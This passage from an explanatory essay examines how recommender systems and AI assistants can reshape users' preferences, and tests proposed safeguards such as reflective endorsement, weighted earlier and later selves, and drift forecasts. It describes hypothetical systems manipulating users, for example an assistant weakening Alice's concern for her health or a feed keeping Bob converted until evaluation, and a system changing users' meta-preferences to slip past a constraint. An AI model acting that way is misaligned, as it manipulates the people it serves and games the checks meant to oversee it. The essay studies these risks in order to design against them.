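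Ratings can also favour the more harmful system. In two studies reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic AI's answers about 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one. They also had more confidence in the sycophantic AI's ability and morality.

People can also come to endorse a loss without anyone persuading them. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for preferences that adjust in this way to what is available. If a feed never shows someone jazz, they may sincerely say they don't miss it.

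Elster distinguished this from learning, and suggested that an adaptive preference tends to reverse when the missing option returns. A platform could test for this by restoring jazz to the feed for several weeks and asking the user again. If they then want jazz, their earlier contentment was poor evidence that they had no interest in it. If they still don't want it, they may have learned that it isn't for them, but an influence with lasting effects could produce the same answer. In the Hong Kong study, two weeks without the chatbot were not enough to undo its effect.

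### A test from the final state

Kanwal and Tran turn approval afterwards into a formal constraint, which they call *reflective endorsement*. Let τ be everything that happens over some period, including changes in the person, and let θ_T be the person's preferences at the end. A policy is admissible if

D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl

D_refl measures the person's dissatisfaction when they look back from θ_T. It is high if they would prefer some readily available alternative to what happened. The designer will tolerate dissatisfaction up to ε_refl.

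Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of measure open. For Bob, a simple one is the gap between the score of what happened and the score of the best available alternative, both judged by Bob as he is at the end. Over ten steps, three policies give these results:

| Policy | Bob at the end | Score of what happened | Best available score | Dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never show conspiracy content | Original | 100 | 100 | 0 |
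| Show it every time | Converted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Show it nine times, then stop | Original | −890 | 100 | 990 |

Leaving Bob alone and converting him permanently both satisfy the constraint at any tolerance. The third policy fails because it lets him return to his original outlook in time to object. A system that has already converted Bob could therefore satisfy the constraint by keeping him converted until the evaluation.

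Kanwal and Tran mention that a designer could require endorsement over a period instead of at one moment. If the period included the start, the original Bob would score permanent conversion at −1,000, so the policy would fail. But requiring approval from every version of him would bring back much of ParetoUD's caution.

The constraint is one of several in the framework. Another, *inner coherence*, limits how much a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values conflict over time. It would not protect Alice from her assistant, which removed the conflict between her cravings and her wish to be healthy by weakening her concern for her health. She counts as more coherent than if the assistant had kept encouraging her to eat well, because the formula adds up the conflict regardless of which side weakened.

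Kanwal and Tran's limit on influence, which compares the person's preferences with a baseline, could still rule out what happened to Alice. Their rule against increasing factual errors could also rule it out if the assistant had soothed her with false claims about her health. If the assistant had misled her only by changing the subject and choosing what to emphasise, whether the framework ruled this out would depend on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran present the framework as a sketch and haven't tested it on users.

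### When earlier and later selves disagree

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that a decision should give some weight to each of a person's past, present and future values. This gives a way to combine a person's approval before a change with their approval after it, but the result depends on the weights.

Suppose the original Bob's judgement has weight *w* and the converted Bob's has weight 1 − *w*. Over ten steps, the original Bob scores permanent conversion at −1,000 and the converted Bob scores it at 1,000, so the weighted score is 1,000 − 2,000*w*. If the system leaves him alone, the converted Bob never exists and the score is 100. Converting him therefore scores higher if *w* is below 0.45. Someone still has to choose *w* and decide whether the two Bobs' points are comparable.

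Paul and Sunstein (2019) found a related difficulty in a popular test for *nudges*, which are changes in how people encounter their options. Sunstein and Thaler had proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This test gives a clear answer when a sign directs someone to an airport they want to reach. But if a nudge changes a person's values, they may judge it differently afterwards than they would have before.

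The test can also fail when nobody objects. Someone who has children after a campaign encourages it may be glad they did, but they might have been equally glad not to have children if a campaign had encouraged that instead. Their approval afterwards would support either campaign. So if a company reports that 95% of its users are happy with how their tastes have developed, it may have shown only that people tend to like the tastes they have.

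A designer cannot avoid this disagreement by asking what a person *would* want with full information, rational reflection, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin and colleagues point out that these requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than calm ones, and a designer who discounts those moments favours other people's meta-preferences over theirs.

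### Why consent still needs a forecast

Asking people whether they endorse a future change, instead of predicting how they would have changed otherwise, still requires a forecast. People can consent to the change only if someone tells them what it will be, so an error in the forecast makes their consent less informed.

In the running example, policy A raises interest by 20 points, when natural drift alone would have raised it by 4. If the platform wrongly forecasts a drift of 18, it will ask users to accept an extra 2 points, but those who agree will get an extra 16. The platform could avoid relying on the drift forecast by telling users only that their interest will probably rise by 20 points, but then they would not know how much of the change the platform caused. The figure of 20 is also a prediction, and it may be wrong for a new recommender.

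People may also be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants often mentioned quality and personalisation when explaining which emails they wanted AI to help with, but neither factor predicted their actual preferences. The paper suggests that people give reasons that sound professional because they don't like to admit wanting to avoid effort. A user who asks a news feed for more foreign policy and less celebrity gossip may also be saying what sounds respectable rather than what they prefer.

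Asking a question can also change the answer. A system that gains from a particular answer may learn to phrase questions to get it, so researchers or an outside committee should write them instead. To test whether being asked changes users' preferences, a platform could ask only a random half of its users and check whether their preferences then develop differently from everyone else's.

Ashton and Franklin point out a more serious loophole, in which a system that must respect users' meta-preferences tries to change them first, then changes ordinary preferences with the users' permission. They leave open how easily a system could change meta-preferences. A designer could reduce the incentive to do so by scoring the system against the meta-preferences users had before they used it, or against a forecast of how those would have developed without it. The first option risks locking in the old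 meta-preferences, and the second requires a forecast of their natural drift as well as that of ordinary preferences.

### A forecast that flags and wishes that decide

A combined design can use the forecast to find changes that need a decision and the user's own wishes to make the decision. It might work as follows:

1. Before using the feed, the user records which changes they want, which they don't want and which means of influence they accept.
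2. The platform predicts natural drift and the feed's effect, and flags any topic in which they differ by more than 5 points.
3. If the user asked for the change and accepted the means, the platform reduces or removes the penalty. Otherwise the full penalty applies.
4. If the recorded wishes don't settle the matter, the platform asks the user, and the penalty stays in place until they answer.
5. After some weeks with less of the topic in the feed, the platform asks the user again whether they approve.

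Suppose natural drift is 4 points and the forecast is correct. For a user who strongly wants to become an enthusiast, the platform removes the penalty, so policy A scores 10 and policy B scores 7. For everyone else, A scores 2 and B scores 6, as before.

A mild wish should count for less. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, someone who vaguely wishes they liked opera may not want to spend a year listening to it. In the platform example, A beats B only if the user's wish reduces the penalty by more than 57%, so the platform needs to know how strong that wish is.

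The design deals with only one of the two errors that a wrong forecast can cause. The table shows what happens when the platform considers policy A for a user who has recorded no wish:

| True drift | Forecast drift | Apparent effect of the system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | The platform asks the user |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | Nobody asks, and the platform misses the manipulation |
| 18 | 4 | 16 | The platform asks, and the user can allow the change |
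| 18 | 18 | 2 | Nobody asks, and the change goes ahead as it should |

Users can correct a forecast that would have blocked a legitimate change, but not one that hides manipulation, because the platform never consults them in that case. To catch such manipulation, the platform could also flag any total change of more than 15 points, regardless of the forecast. It would then ask users about many changes that would have happened anyway, which is a modest burden if the questions are short and infrequent.

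Recorded wishes also need protection from the system. Alice, for example, asks her assistant to refuse any later order for unhealthy food. Elster used the story of Ulysses, who has his crew tie him to the mast before he hears the Sirens, as a model for such requests. But Alice's doctor might change her diet, so she must be able to withdraw the request. The designer could make withdrawal take effect after a week, during which the assistant doesn't raise the subject. The delay would protect her from a passing craving, but not from months of gentle reassurance from the assistant. The platform would notice that influence only by comparing how she changed with a forecast of how she would have changed without the assistant.

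### Prompting people to say what they want

Whether people would keep their wishes up to date is an empirical question. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension that helps people record and revise what they want from YouTube Shorts. For example, if someone watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may offer to record a wish to avoid video games. It then adds and removes videos to match the person's wishes, and simulates viewing to steer YouTube's algorithm.

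Fifteen people took part for ten days. One group used the full system, and the other used a version in which they had to record wishes and start the adjustments without prompts. People with prompts revised their wishes 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those without (equivalent to one revision among seven people). Those without prompts were more likely to forget that the system existed. Videos that people said they wanted made up 49.3% of the feed with prompts and 20.3% without. The two groups found the systems about equally easy to use.

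These results suggest that a form completed at sign-up would soon be out of date, and that brief prompts during use can help. But the prompts also influence people, because the extension proposes wishes they might not have thought of themselves. A feed that closely matches those wishes may partly reflect the extension's suggestions.

Barua and colleagues didn't forecast natural drift, so their system can detect a mismatch between a feed and a person's wishes but not a gradual change in the wishes themselves. A trial that added a forecast would need to run much longer than their ten days, because at the running example's rate of 4 points a year, natural drift in ten days is only about a tenth of a point.
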